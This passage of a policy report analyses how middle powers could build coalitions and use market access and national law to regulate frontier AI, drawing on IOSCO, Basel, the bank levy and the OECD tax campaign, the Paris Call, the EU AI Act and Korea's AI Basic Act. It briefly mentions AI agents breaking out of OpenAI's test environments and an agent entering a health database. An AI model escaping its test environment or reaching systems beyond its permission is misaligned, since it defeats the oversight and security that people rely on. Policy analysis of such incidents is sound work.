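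Simmons disagrees with Bach and Newman most about what an outsider can do for itself. If Simmons is right, a country outside the main centres can do little except decide how quickly to adjust. Bach and Newman's account gives it more options, because a government can train investigators and pass laws much faster than it can enlarge its stock market. But they treat this capacity as a way to turn market size into influence, so their theory offers less to a very small country.

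IOSCO's history does not settle the argument. The invitations of February 2009 fit both theories, since Brazil, China and India had large markets and developing regulatory systems. Market size does not explain why Mexico had a seat on the Technical Committee and Korea, with a larger stock market, had none. Korea had not yet passed IOSCO's test, which fits Bach and Newman's theory better. But most of the 52 regulators that had passed by March 2009 had no seat either, and Switzerland had one without passing. Early membership seems to have mattered a good deal.

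Emerging markets gained little control over IOSCO through their votes. According to Mondo Visione, they made up more than 80% of its ordinary members in 2012. Yet in May of that year, the African and Middle Eastern members were still discussing how emerging markets could take a more active part in decisions.

Passing the test gave regulators another way to gain influence. The Screening Group, whose members come from regulators that have signed, proposed the powers in the enhanced memorandum and issues opinions on what both memoranda mean. Emerging markets have places on its verification teams, so some former applicants could help decide what the next test would require. There is no public record of which of them proposed what.

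A small regulator that is a trusted source of information can also get evidence from New York or London for its own cases, and larger regulators need its help when a suspect uses a bank in its territory. This does not by itself give it a say over standards on, for instance, hedge funds.

The Growth and Emerging Markets Committee, formerly the Emerging Markets Committee, has 117 members. In October 2012 the new Board steered it towards market development, technical assistance and training. Its 2023 review of training needs led to a larger IOSCO training programme, so it can set part of the agenda. In 2024 it surveyed 41 jurisdictions on companies' sustainability reporting and set up a network to help members use standards written by a separate body. The work it reports for that year includes no change to the wording of an IOSCO standard, and no documented case of such a change is available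 from other years.

Middle powers have done better at winning office. Belgium had no seat on the Technical Committee in July 2009. In May 2026, the chairman of its regulator won a third term as chair of the Board, according to Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Elects New Board Leadership* (2026). The elected vice-chairs come from Japan, Ontario and the United States. Egypt's regulator is also a vice-chair because it leads the emerging markets committee.

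### Exchanging test results on AI models

AI safety institutes have already jointly tested some models. A memorandum like IOSCO's would also let any qualified institute ask another for evidence under terms agreed in advance.

Suppose that Canada, Korea, Britain and Kenya started a similar arrangement for their AI institutes. Each institute would have to show that it could obtain test results and incident records from developers, by law or by contract, and pass them to a foreign counterpart. It would also have to protect them from hackers and from freedom-of-information requests. A team from the other countries would check whether each institute met these requirements.

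IOSCO's test is mostly about law, but an AI version would need a practical exam too, because a badly run evaluation can make a dangerous model look safe. The examiners could give every applicant the same openly released model, whose abilities they had already measured, and see whether the applicant's results came close to their own.

Suppose the Korean institute reports that a new model completed 12 of 40 hacking tasks, and the Canadian institute reports 33. Both could be right if the Korean institute gave the model one attempt at each task and the Canadian institute gave it five. If the model has a 30% chance of completing each task in one attempt, it should complete about 12. With five independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once rises to 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, so it should complete about 33. The scores are of little use to either institute unless they also share the number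 of attempts, the exact version of the model, the tools it could use and whether its safeguards were on. To find mistakes, they would also need the tasks and the logs of what the model did.

Incident reports would need similar detail. After an OpenAI agent entered Australia's health statistics database, Australia would have wanted the agent's logs and instructions, the weakness it exploited and a list of any other systems it had reached. OpenAI, an American company, would hold most of that information. Australia could get it through the memorandum only if an American agency had signed and could obtain the records, but the US order of June 2026 relies on companies giving access voluntarily.

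Developers would have good reasons to refuse some requests. If test questions leak into training data, the test becomes worthless. Attackers can use logs to learn how to get past a model's safeguards, and plaintiffs could use an incident report as evidence in a lawsuit. A developer might also worry that results sent to Canada or France would reach Cohere or Mistral.

The developers' home governments have further reasons not to share information. A model's ability to break into computer networks also interests militaries, and the United States already classifies part of its process for designating frontier models. The United States also has less to gain from exchanging information about AI than it did in securities, where its investigators needed bank records from small countries. Most of the information about frontier models is already in the United States or China.

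An AI agreement could meet some of these objections by borrowing from IOSCO's rules. A request under IOSCO's memorandum must follow a set form, and the regulator that receives the evidence can use it only for permitted purposes. An AI version could bar institutes from passing results to domestic developers or trade ministries. It could also copy the two tiers of the enhanced memorandum, with incident reports and test summaries at the lower tier and logs and test questions at the higher one.

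Even a good agreement may go unused at first. When IOSCO reviewed how its members regulate crypto-assets, it found they still made limited use of existing channels for sharing information, according to Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Reviews Implementation Of Recommendations For Crypto And Digital Asset Markets* (2025). Institutes would need both permission to answer requests and staff with time to do so.

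The four countries could start without the United States. IOSCO's memorandum had only eight signatories in its first year, and institutes can test any model on sale in their own markets and compare results. But unless a frontier state or its developers took part, they would usually learn of a dangerous ability only after the model's release.

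## Building a coalition

Canada, Korea, Britain and Kenya could not make an American developer hand over its incident logs unless they had something the developer or its government wanted, and few middle powers have enough leverage alone. A coalition combines what its members control. It also gives each member something to bargain with, because a frontier state that wants to weaken the group may offer one of them concessions to leave.

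### Blocs, issue coalitions and mixed coalitions

A standing bloc takes common positions on many subjects over many years. The EU is a bloc by treaty, and the BRICS group of large emerging countries tries to act as a bloc when it demands changes at the International Monetary Fund. Members disagree on many questions, so they hold the bloc together by trading favours. India might support a Brazilian demand it cares little about and expect Brazil's support later. An outsider can split the bloc by raising a subject on which the members compete, or by offering one member more than those future favours are worth.

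An issue coalition forms around a single proposal and may dissolve once the negotiation ends. Its members can be rivals on everything else. Such a coalition can block a text much more easily than it can write one, because its members can oppose the same sentence for different reasons but must agree on the words to replace it. A chair can split the coalition with an amendment that satisfies half of its members, who then have little reason to stay.

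Governments can also form coalitions with companies, scientists or campaign groups. This may let a middle power recruit a developer whose own government refuses to take part. Companies tend to stay while their promises are easy to keep or they expect competitors to make the same ones. If a large competitor stays out and wins customers by releasing models faster, member companies will be tempted to leave or interpret their promises loosely.

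A coalition becomes easier to split as members leave. Suppose five states ask the United States for early access to safety test results, which each state values at 10. Together they have a 50% chance of success, so staying in is worth 5 to each. The United States offers one of them a private arrangement worth 6, and it accepts. If the chance of success for the remaining four falls to 30%, staying is worth 3 to each, and an offer worth 4 is enough to win over the next state. The members could protect themselves by agreeing at the start to share with the whole group any access that one of them obtains. The United States could then not give access to one member without giving it to all five.

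### Why no bloc formed in Basel

The emerging countries that joined the Basel Committee in 2009 looked like a natural bloc. Brazil, Russia, India and China held their first summit as a group that June, and South Africa soon joined them. In 2014 the five agreed to set up their own development bank and a pool of currency reserves, partly out of frustration with the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund.

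They did nothing similar for bank regulation. Walter searched the BRICS summit documents and found many complaints about Western dominance of the Fund but none about the Basel Committee. When he asked officials from emerging countries about a "BRICS Basel" or an "Asian Basel", they often seemed perplexed. Europeans and North Americans still held the top posts in Basel in 2019, as they did in Washington, but the newcomers seldom objected in public.

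Walter argues that the newcomers had less reason to organise against the committee because they benefited from membership, above all through learning. A rival committee would have consisted mostly of the regulators who had come to Basel to learn.

The newcomers also had different banking problems. In 2018 credit equalled 205% of GDP in China, 71% in South Africa, 42% in Mexico and 23% in Argentina, according to the figures Walter cites. Stricter capital rules might help China restrain a lending boom, but Argentina had little lending to curb. Foreign banks dominate the Mexican market, so Mexico had to worry about how foreign regulators would treat the parent companies. China, with an economy more than 38 times the size of South Africa's, could also expect to gain influence on its own.

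The main disputes over Basel III were between the United States and Europe, so an emerging country with a complaint could often find a rich country to back it, as several did on trade finance. A rich country's backing helped more than another newcomer's.

Another possible explanation is that nobody can start a rival to a standard that everyone already uses. Walter doubts that this applies to the Basel rules, because they leave so much to national discretion that two versions could exist side by side, whereas a bank's payment message fails if it doesn't fit the SWIFT format. His argument is convincing for the rules but less so for the meetings, since a regulator gains most from attending the ones where the Americans and Europeans are present. He may also have missed some coordination, because the committee negotiates in private.

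Middle powers play different roles in the AI industry. Korea sells memory chips, Canada has a model developer, and Kenya mainly buys AI services. They could probably agree on incident reporting long before they agreed on export controls or industrial subsidies.

### Canada and the 2010 bank levy

The fight over a global bank levy brought together states that shared no wider programme. In September 2009 the G20 leaders asked the International Monetary Fund how the financial sector could help pay for the previous year's rescues. Its interim report in April 2010 proposed a levy on all financial institutions, to cover the cost of dealing with future failures, and a tax on the sum of their profits and pay. The Fund wanted governments to act together because banks might otherwise move business to countries without the taxes.

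Britain, France and Germany supported a levy. President Obama had already proposed an American levy in January, of 0.15% a year on certain debts of the largest financial firms. A firm with $1 trillion of such debts would have paid $1.5 billion a year.

Canada's government led the opposition to the levy. No Canadian bank had failed or needed the state to buy its shares, although the government had bought nearly C$70 billion of insured mortgages from banks to keep them lending. Finance Minister Jim Flaherty argued that the levy would punish banks that had managed their risks well. He also thought a rescue fund would encourage banks to be reckless, because they would count on it. In May 2010 Canadian ministers took this case abroad, including to India.

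Australia, Japan, Brazil, India and China also resisted a common levy. Their banks had come through the crisis without the large public bailouts seen in America and Europe, so their governments saw little reason to tax them. In India and China the state also owned most of the largest banks, so a levy would partly have moved public money from one account to another. These governments could refuse the proposal together without agreeing on how to regulate banks.

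Canada also offered an alternative, contingent capital. A bank would issue debt that turned into shares if it came close to failing, so its investors would bear the loss before taxpayers did. This let the opponents answer the charge that they were merely protecting banks.

G20 finance ministers gave up on a uniform levy when they met in Busan in early June. Three weeks later, Canada hosted the G20 leaders in Toronto. Their declaration kept the principle that the financial sector should make a "fair and substantial contribution" to the cost of rescues, but it said of the method: "Some countries are pursuing a financial levy. Other countries are pursuing different approaches."

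This is good evidence that a middle power changed a text, since the United States and the three largest European economies had wanted something else. They could give way without losing much, however, because each remained free to tax its own banks. Britain, Germany and France all had levies by the end of 2011, and Korea introduced one on banks' foreign-currency debts in August of that year. Obama's proposal never passed Congress. Canada's alternative, contingent capital, made more progress. In January 2011 the Basel Committee required certain bank debts and preferred shares to absorb losses when a bank was no longer viable. Regulators in other countries had also favoured contingent capital, so Canada deserves only part of the credit.

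The G20's consensus rule helped Canada because Canada wanted to block a proposal. Most middle powers in AI want new rules, so consensus helps the United States, which can block them. Middle powers could still use Canada's method defensively, for example to keep a G20 text from discouraging national safety laws.

### Small states against the OECD

Almost none of the governments that resisted the OECD's tax campaign belonged to the organisation, so they had no veto. In 1998 the OECD published a report on "harmful tax competition", meaning low taxes and secrecy that draw money away from other countries. Switzerland and Luxembourg, two members with bank secrecy laws, abstained. In June 2000 the OECD named 35 tax havens, most of them tiny, and gave them until July 2001 to promise reforms or face "defensive measures", such as the loss of tax benefits for companies that dealt with them.

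J. C. Sharman's *Havens in a Storm* (2006) describes how the small states used the OECD's own principles against it. They pointed out that the OECD promoted competition but condemned it in taxation, and that it demanded reforms from outsiders that two of its own members had refused to accept. According to Sharman, these criticisms hurt the OECD because its influence depends on its reputation for impartial expertise, which it put at risk by threatening small islands.

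The havens found outside allies. The Commonwealth, whose members included many of the havens as well as Britain, Canada and Australia, helped arrange a meeting with the OECD in Barbados in January 2001. In Washington, a new lobby group called the Center for Freedom and Prosperity told conservatives that the OECD's campaign threatened low taxes everywhere. Members of the Congressional Black Caucus, who agreed with the Center on little else, objected to the damage the campaign could do to Caribbean economies.

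On 10 May 2001 Paul O'Neill, the new US Treasury secretary, announced that the United States would not support efforts to dictate other countries' tax rates or systems. He wanted the OECD to concentrate on exchanging information about suspected tax evaders. In November the OECD narrowed its campaign toward information exchange and extended the deadline to February 2002. It also agreed not to punish havens sooner than members with similar practices. Many havens then made promises that depended on Switzerland and other members doing the same. By April 2002 only seven remained on the OECD's list of uncooperative havens.

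Sharman considers the contest of arguments the most important factor. But the main concessions came after O'Neill's statement, and the OECD could hardly organise sanctions without its biggest member, which suggests a larger role for the United States. An administration that wanted to cut taxes might have turned against the campaign anyway. The small states and their allies probably influenced how soon it did so, and their demand for equal treatment remained in the revised terms.

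The havens later lost much of what they had won. Governments needed revenue after the financial crisis, and in April 2009 the G20 threatened sanctions against countries that kept bank secrecy. Under a 2010 US law, foreign banks that did not report their American clients could lose 30% of certain payments from the United States. The havens gave up much of their secrecy within a few years, though they did gain equal membership in the OECD's reorganised forum on tax transparency. Middle powers in AI should expect similar swings. A change of government in Washington could bring them a powerful ally on safety rules, but they would do well to get the rules into law before the government changes again.

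### Carney's appeal to middle powers

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called on middle powers to unite in a speech at Davos on 20 January 2026. He described the change in the international order as "a rupture, not a transition", according to the University of Bath's *The UK and Canada*, which proposes that Britain and Canada lead a coalition. He was concerned that countries might have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers" (hyperscalers are the giant cloud computing companies). *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, from the British defence institute RUSI, repeats that phrase and argues that Britain and Canada each lack the scale to escape the choice alone.

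Canada favours flexible coalitions on particular issues over a standing bloc, according to Oxford Political Review's *Beyond the Carney Moment*. Former British foreign secretary William Hague argues that Western, Islamic and other middle powers must work together to keep international cooperation going while America, Russia and China all try to revise the existing order.

Middle powers did badly in an early test of their ability to act together, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February without consulting NATO allies. Oxford Political Review reports that Canada issued its own general statement while Britain, France and Germany issued another, and that no common position among middle powers followed. War is a harsh test for a coalition on technology, because governments that rely on American protection have more to lose by speaking out about a war. Still, Canada had the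 contacts to arrange a joint response but did not.

The essay recommends separate coalitions for separate purposes. Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates could be a useful partner on data centres, but democracies that include either in a human rights coalition may end up with weaker standards. Canada's AI strategy already lists both Gulf states as partners, alongside India, Japan and several European countries.

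In June, experts and officials met at the British High Commission in Ottawa to discuss the *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio oversees. Several speakers, whom journalists could not identify under the meeting's rules, wanted middle powers to create an authority over AI companies that was separate from both the United States and China, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. One adviser thought Canada needed a coalition because "nothing would happen" if Carney called for a pause in AI development by himself.

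The adviser was right about Canada but did not explain why a coalition would do better. Ten governments that cannot stop a training run individually cannot stop one together either, unless they can jointly withhold something such as a market or a component. Another speaker said that employees of American AI companies wanted middle powers to act because the employees distrusted the US government. This claim was secondhand and anonymous, and employees do not decide what their companies release. But they could become useful allies, particularly if other governments gave them a safe way to report problems.

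The same week, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a coalition led by the United States, and Carney reportedly agreed that the country could lead one. This is consistent with his Davos speech, since a coalition on AI safety could have a different leader from one on trade, but it weakened the case for a separate authority. Washington had just shown how much more power it had by ordering Anthropic to take its newest models offline. SecurityWeek reported that the order increased European distrust of American control over AI.

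Some advocates want middle powers to build AI models together. In November 2025 the Paris Peace Forum (2025) presented a plan by Bengio and researchers at institutes in Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Sweden to pool computing power, data and talent. Sharing computers would commit members more firmly than a declaration would, because a country that left would lose access to what it had paid for. Members would also have to agree on how much each pays and where to build the data centres, and disputes over these questions can split a group before it builds anything.

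Partnerships of two face fewer such disputes. Canada and the EU signed a memorandum on AI cooperation in December 2025 and held a summit in October 2026. Unlike Canada, the EU has a large market and a law that binds foreign developers. A bilateral agreement could let Canadian officials join European work on testing and incidents, though the EU could still write its rules without them.

On 21 September, in the largest effort of the autumn, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI systems. France did not sign, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, although it was about to chair the Security Council's meeting on the same subject. Seven weeks later it gathered signatures for its own text.

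### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron brought together about fifty heads of government, company executives and researchers on 9 November, some in Paris and others by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The first six states to sign were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) also lists ten companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere, and four civil society groups, including Bengio's LawZero.

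A day later, the list in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also included Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. The Dutch list omitted, without explanation, the Japanese company Sakana AI, which was on the Canadian list.

| Subject | What signatories agreed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | To publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and set up a public repository | Which tests, by what date, and who runs the repository |
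| Outside testing | Developers support independent evaluators "where appropriate" | Who decides when it is appropriate |
| Shutdown | Developers build ways to restrict, pause or shut down models they control, including during training and internal use | When a developer must use them |
| Incidents | They recognise the value of common categories and timely sharing | Whether to create a new mechanism at all |
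| Whistleblowers | Governments offer confidential channels for reporting serious risks | How to protect staff in countries that have not signed |
| Liability | Governments recognise that laws should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders | Any common rule |

The promise on shutdown matters most because it covers unreleased models. The agents that broke out of OpenAI's test environments in July were in use inside the company. The promise on test results is the easiest to check, since anyone will be able to see whether the repository exists and whether OpenAI's entries are comparable with Anthropic's.

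Other clauses require little of the American companies. Signatories commit to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have established or recognised. The United States has no mandatory federal standard for releasing frontier models, so this clause mostly restates duties that OpenAI and Anthropic already have under state laws and in foreign markets. They can also partly meet the clause on outside testing through existing arrangements.

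The signatories did not all publish the same text, though the differences are small. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) list verification among the areas that need immediate results, while the Canadian version mentions only transparency, incident reporting and risk management. Neither the French nor the Dutch government explains the extra word. The discrepancy may have come from a late change to the draft, and it would matter if the group later tried to check what companies had done.

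The United States and China did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still took part in the discussion. Korea, Germany and India were also absent from the published lists. By contrast, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu all joined voluntary safety commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024.

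The French safety organisation CeSIA complained that the Paris Call was too weak, and Stanciuc notes that it set no shared limits on risk. Nichols (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, adds that nobody had explained how the signatories would enforce it. These criticisms are fair, but France obtained written promises from two leading frontier developers without their government's signature, which a treaty among states could not have done. If OpenAI now opposed a French or Canadian law requiring shutdown mechanisms, it would have to explain why it had promised to build them.

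Google's absence is the greatest threat to the arrangement. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with Google for the same customers, and either could say it cannot bear costs that Google avoids. Britain is best placed to bring Google in, because Google DeepMind is headquartered in London and the British government has now signed.

### Britain's G20 year

Advocates and critics of a coalition disagree mainly about what middle powers can accomplish before the United States and China join. The analyst Anton Leicht, who also argues against domestic regulation of frontier AI, doubts that such a coalition can achieve much. Advocates reply that rules take years to prepare, and that states that wait may have to accept whatever the two powers agree. Pax Silica, an American framework, supports their point. Brookings argues that Japan and Korea joined it because middle powers had not built their own.

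Chatham House, a British institute of international affairs, sees a limited role for Britain. Its *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), published in October, finds that middle powers increasingly recognise the need to cooperate and urges Britain to help. In December, Krasodomski (2026) argued in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain could use its G20 presidency to seek safeguards against losing control of AI, but would need the support of the United States and China.

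Chatham House's *Saving global economic governance from the 'Trump shock'* (2026) made a bolder proposal for the world economy, a "third pole" of countries that would uphold economic rules without either power. The difference makes sense because countries in a trade agreement can apply its rules to their own commerce even if others stay out. A third pole in AI would include few frontier developers, so it could regulate the sale and use of AI but would have little control over training.

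Prime Minister Andy Burnham set out Britain's aims before a parliamentary committee on 30 November. He wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He hopes for a G20 deal in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that the proposed "Manchester Compact" would cover human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks.

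Britain still has to settle its own position. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that in October ministers were struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover. Other governments will find it hard to back a British text until they know what Britain would require at home.

The G20 is also weaker than it was in 2010. The United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit in November 2025. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Can Middle Powers Make the US-Led G20 Relevant?* describes a workshop at which experts disagreed fiercely over whether the group still mattered. For AI, though, the G20 has one clear advantage over the Paris Call because the United States and China are both members.

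The compact's general statement on human control might win everyone's agreement because it commits governments to little. Incident reporting has a realistic chance because of the channel that the United States and China have already agreed on. Independent safety checks, if compulsory, are the part the United States is most likely to veto.

Britain could prepare for that veto by agreeing a detailed text on safety checks with Canada, Japan, France and other willing states before the summit. If the United States rejected it, the leaders could follow the Toronto formula by recording that some countries require independent checks while others take different approaches. The supporters would then have to apply the checks in their own markets, as Britain, France and Germany did when they introduced their own bank levies.

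## Using market access and national law

A government that cannot get the G20 to agree to compulsory safety checks can write them into its own law. It decides who may sell to its people, so a foreign developer that wants those customers has a reason to obey, even though the government usually has no power over the developer's offices and staff abroad.

### When a developer will comply

Obeying a foreign rule makes financial sense for a company if it costs no more than the company expects to lose by refusing. That expected loss is the profit at stake multiplied by the chance that the government enforces the rule. In symbols, the company complies if

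C ≤ p × V

where C is the cost of compliance, p is the chance of enforcement, and V is the profit the company would lose along with the market.

In a hypothetical example, complying with a rule costs a developer $1 billion. The developer earns $0.6 billion in each state that might adopt the rule. Each state that adopts it has a one-in-two chance of enforcing it, which would cost a developer that refused to comply its revenue there. If only one state adopts the rule, refusing costs the developer an expected $0.3 billion, so it refuses. If five states adopt the same rule, and one change satisfies all of them, refusing costs an expected $1.5 billion (5 × $0.6 billion × ½), so the developer complies. Four states would also be enough, at $1.2 billion, but three would not, at $0.9 billion.

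A lone state cannot solve this problem with stricter enforcement or bigger fines, because the most it can make a company spend is roughly the profit the company earns there. Even if enforcement were certain, the developer would give up only $0.6 billion by leaving, less than the $1 billion cost of staying.

The five states also need matching rules. If each required a different change costing $1 billion, the developer would weigh $1 billion against $0.3 billion in each market and refuse them all. The EU has an advantage because one law covers 27 countries. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, recommends that the EU go further and build a "credible countermodel" in partnership with middle powers.

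This condition leaves out companies' other motives. A developer may refuse a rule that costs little to follow because it expects other governments to copy the rule, or accept an expensive one to win a regulator's trust.

The government also risks losing the developer's model. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a rule would be worth $0.3 billion a year to the state, and that losing the model would cost its users $2 billion. If the developer will either comply or leave, the rule is worth adopting only if the chance that it leaves is below about 13%. An expected $0.1 billion of damage from American retaliation lowers that threshold to about 9%. Users lose less if they can switch to a rival model, but a rule that applies to every developer may drive out the rivals too.

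Britain apparently made a similar calculation in December 2026, when it ruled out an AI law of its own for fear of losing access to the most advanced models, according to *AI 경고 쏟아져도 독자 규제법 선 그은 英…"최첨단 AI 접근권만 막힐 듯* (진, 2026). British diplomats will therefore ask the G20 for independent safety checks that British law does not require.

### Changing the model or only its paperwork

Even if a developer complies, people in other countries benefit only if the developer changes something they also use. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called the spread of EU rules through companies' worldwide practices the "Brussels effect". The usual example is the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Companies rebuilt their systems for storing and processing data to comply with it, and then had little reason to keep weaker systems for everyone else.

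AI may be different. Christoph (2026), cited by Schwab and colleagues, argues that developers can vary their compliance by market. Training the model is the expensive part, and the same model can serve every country, so a developer can give European customers full risk assessments and other customers much less at little extra cost.

A national law's effect abroad therefore depends on what it requires. A law that made a developer remove instructions for growing dangerous viruses from its training data would change the model for everyone, while a law that required a published summary of risks would change only a document. A developer can also block certain answers with a filter that applies in only one country. Testing does not itself change a model, but a developer that finds a fault while testing for one regulator may well correct it everywhere.

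Schwab and colleagues also give the opposing view, from Iradukunda (2025), that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a worldwide minimum for the companies that have signed it. The code's safety measures apply to the model throughout, and making a separate model for each market would be expensive. This argument is plausible for safety work during training, which a developer does once, but less so for reports and user notices.

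### The EU's rules after the 2026 amendments

The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must carry out adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The maximum fine for breaking these duties is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

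The code of practice describes in much more detail how a developer can meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that refuses must still obey the Act, but it can show that it does in another way.

In 2026 the EU amended the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus, which postponed most duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027 or later, but left the main duties on general-purpose models in place. Schwab and colleagues report two changes that affect developers directly. The Commission lost its power to make a code apply generally, so the detailed safety measures bind only companies that sign. Certain providers now report incidents to the EU's AI Office instead of to national authorities, which should help one regulator see patterns.

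The evidence that the Act has changed models outside Europe is weak. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the American policy institute CSIS, compares the code with six US state bills, the commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024, and a proposal by Anthropic. All of them ask developers to write and publish a safety framework, and to assess and reduce risks. These similarities may not reflect European influence, because the Seoul commitments came more than a year before the code. CSIS also finds that the state bills that became law were the modest ones that resembled what companies already did. Developers and governments in several places probably influenced one another.

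The EU has had limited success in getting other governments to copy its AI Act. Schwab and colleagues found that no other jurisdiction in their study had adopted the Act's category of general-purpose models by name. Chile's government based a bill closely on the Act, but two local experts expected the bill to go no further in its present form. *Brussels effect or experimentalism* argues that the Act is mostly procedural and open-ended, and that its influence is more likely to come through regulators learning from one another than through the Brussels effect. If so, other governments may adopt the EU's tests and reporting forms before its legal duties.

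The Act may also have reduced Europeans' access to AI. An opinion piece from the FII Institute (2026), a Saudi foundation, notes that the largest provider of open models held back European releases in 2024 and 2025 over regulatory risk. It also cites a survey of over 1,000 technology firms in which nearly 60% of developers in the EU and Britain reported launch delays. Britain does not apply the AI Act, so the Act cannot explain the whole figure. Data protection law, which applies in both the EU and Britain, is another likely cause.

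### What twenty jurisdictions have put into law

A shared rule would need several middle powers with binding law on AI models, and few have any. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, by reading their laws, guidance, strategies and bills directly. They looked for provisions on assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. If a full search found nothing, they recorded an absence. Outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction. The study excluded defence and companies' voluntary promises.

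They found 382 provisions in 101 documents, of which only 85, or 22%, were binding. The EU had 26 of the binding provisions and Brazil had 18, while ten jurisdictions had none. Britain's 12 are all in laws on online safety and crime, and none places a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model.

The gap is wider for testing. Of 136 provisions on evaluation, six are binding, and only the EU clearly requires a model's developer to test it. According to Schwab and colleagues' abstract, no binding evaluation duty on developers exists outside the EU, but in their detailed findings they count Article 30 of Korea's AI law as one. The abstract is closer to the text of the law, because Article 30 tells companies to make an effort to get high-impact AI certified before they provide it, which is hard to enforce.

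The study has some bias towards the EU because its categories come partly from the AI Act. It also records what documents require, which can be less strict than what happens in practice. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies read ministry guidance as an order to "obey". Still, a foreign developer can ignore informal pressure more easily than a Japanese company that needs the ministry's goodwill.

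The most serious problem for the condition C ≤ p × V is that the rules define what they cover in different ways. Seventeen jurisdictions define general-purpose AI or something similar, and fifteen of them use a written description of the technology or its output. Only the EU and Korea use a measured property of the model, and their computing thresholds differ by a factor of ten. Governments can negotiate over a number, but two written descriptions may cover different models even when their wording is similar.

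### Korea's AI Basic Act

Apart from the EU, Korea is the only jurisdiction in the study with binding duties for developers of the most advanced models. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The Act covers foreign companies whose systems may affect users in Korea, according to IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. It does not apply to AI solely for defence or national security.

| Type of AI | What it covers | Main duties |
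|---|---|---|
| Generative | Systems that produce text, images, sound or video | Tell users in advance that they are dealing with AI; label the output |
| High-impact | Systems in listed fields, such as lending, that may seriously affect people | Tell users in advance; manage risks, explain results, provide human oversight and keep records |
| Large-scale advanced | Models that used more than 10²⁶ operations in training, use state-of-the-art technology and could broadly affect fundamental rights | Identify, assess and reduce risks; run a risk management system |

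In January the Korean government believed that no existing model, Korean or foreign, met all three conditions in the last row, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. That may no longer be true, because developers have released larger models in the year since.

A large foreign company without an office in Korea must appoint a local representative, who answers the government's questions and is responsible for safety reports. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, a company needs a representative if its total revenue was at least 1 trillion won ($662 million) in the previous year, if its revenue from AI services was at least 10 billion won, or if it averages a million daily users in Korea. When the Korean government announced its plans in September 2025, The Asia Business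 Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* gave OpenAI and Google as examples. The requirement gives Korean officials someone to contact after an incident, which most middle powers lack.

South Korea's penalties are very small. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) puts the maximum fine at 30 million won, or about $21,000, for failing to notify users, failing to appoint a representative, or disobeying a corrective order. Even if a fine were certain, a company would save money by ignoring any duty that cost more than the fine. The ministry can also order a company to suspend a dangerous service, which threatens far more profit. But the maximum fine for disobeying is the same, so compliance depends on how much the company wants to keep doing business in Korea.

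The ministry has put off most of these fines for at least a year. Shin & Kim, a Korean law firm, reports that the delay also covers investigations and corrective orders. The International Trade Administration notes an exception for serious harm, such as loss of life or human rights violations. IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar no bite* quotes the ministry's aim of an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". The grace period cannot end before late January 2027, and no fines had been reported by early December 2026.

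Most of the work so far has been explaining the law. By September the government's help desk had received 461 questions online, 212 of them about transparency (조, 2026, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*). In November lawyers were still asking whom the Act covers. One warned that a bank that builds its own AI to assess loans could argue that it provides loans, not AI, and so need not tell applicants about the system (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). Earlier that month a government committee had decided to revise the Act and other existing laws before writing new ones (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*).

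Another gap is that neither the Act nor its decree requires serious incidents to be reported, according to Schwab and colleagues. Korea's only reporting provision was in voluntary guidelines for financial companies, although the ministry was consulting on a notice for the largest models that might add another. If an AI agent broke into a Korean hospital's records, the Act as it stood in July would not have required the developer to tell the government.

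The Act has probably changed what Korean users see, such as labels on images, more than it has changed any model. But it gives the ministry a legal basis that Korea could strengthen. It could raise the maximum fine with a short amendment, whereas a country with no such law would have to start by writing definitions.

### When Washington retaliates

The harm from foreign retaliation can outweigh everything else in a government's decision. Canada's digital services tax is the clearest example. It was a 3% tax on certain revenue that large technology companies had earned from Canadian users since 2022. American companies would have paid most of it, and the first payments were due on 30 June 2025.

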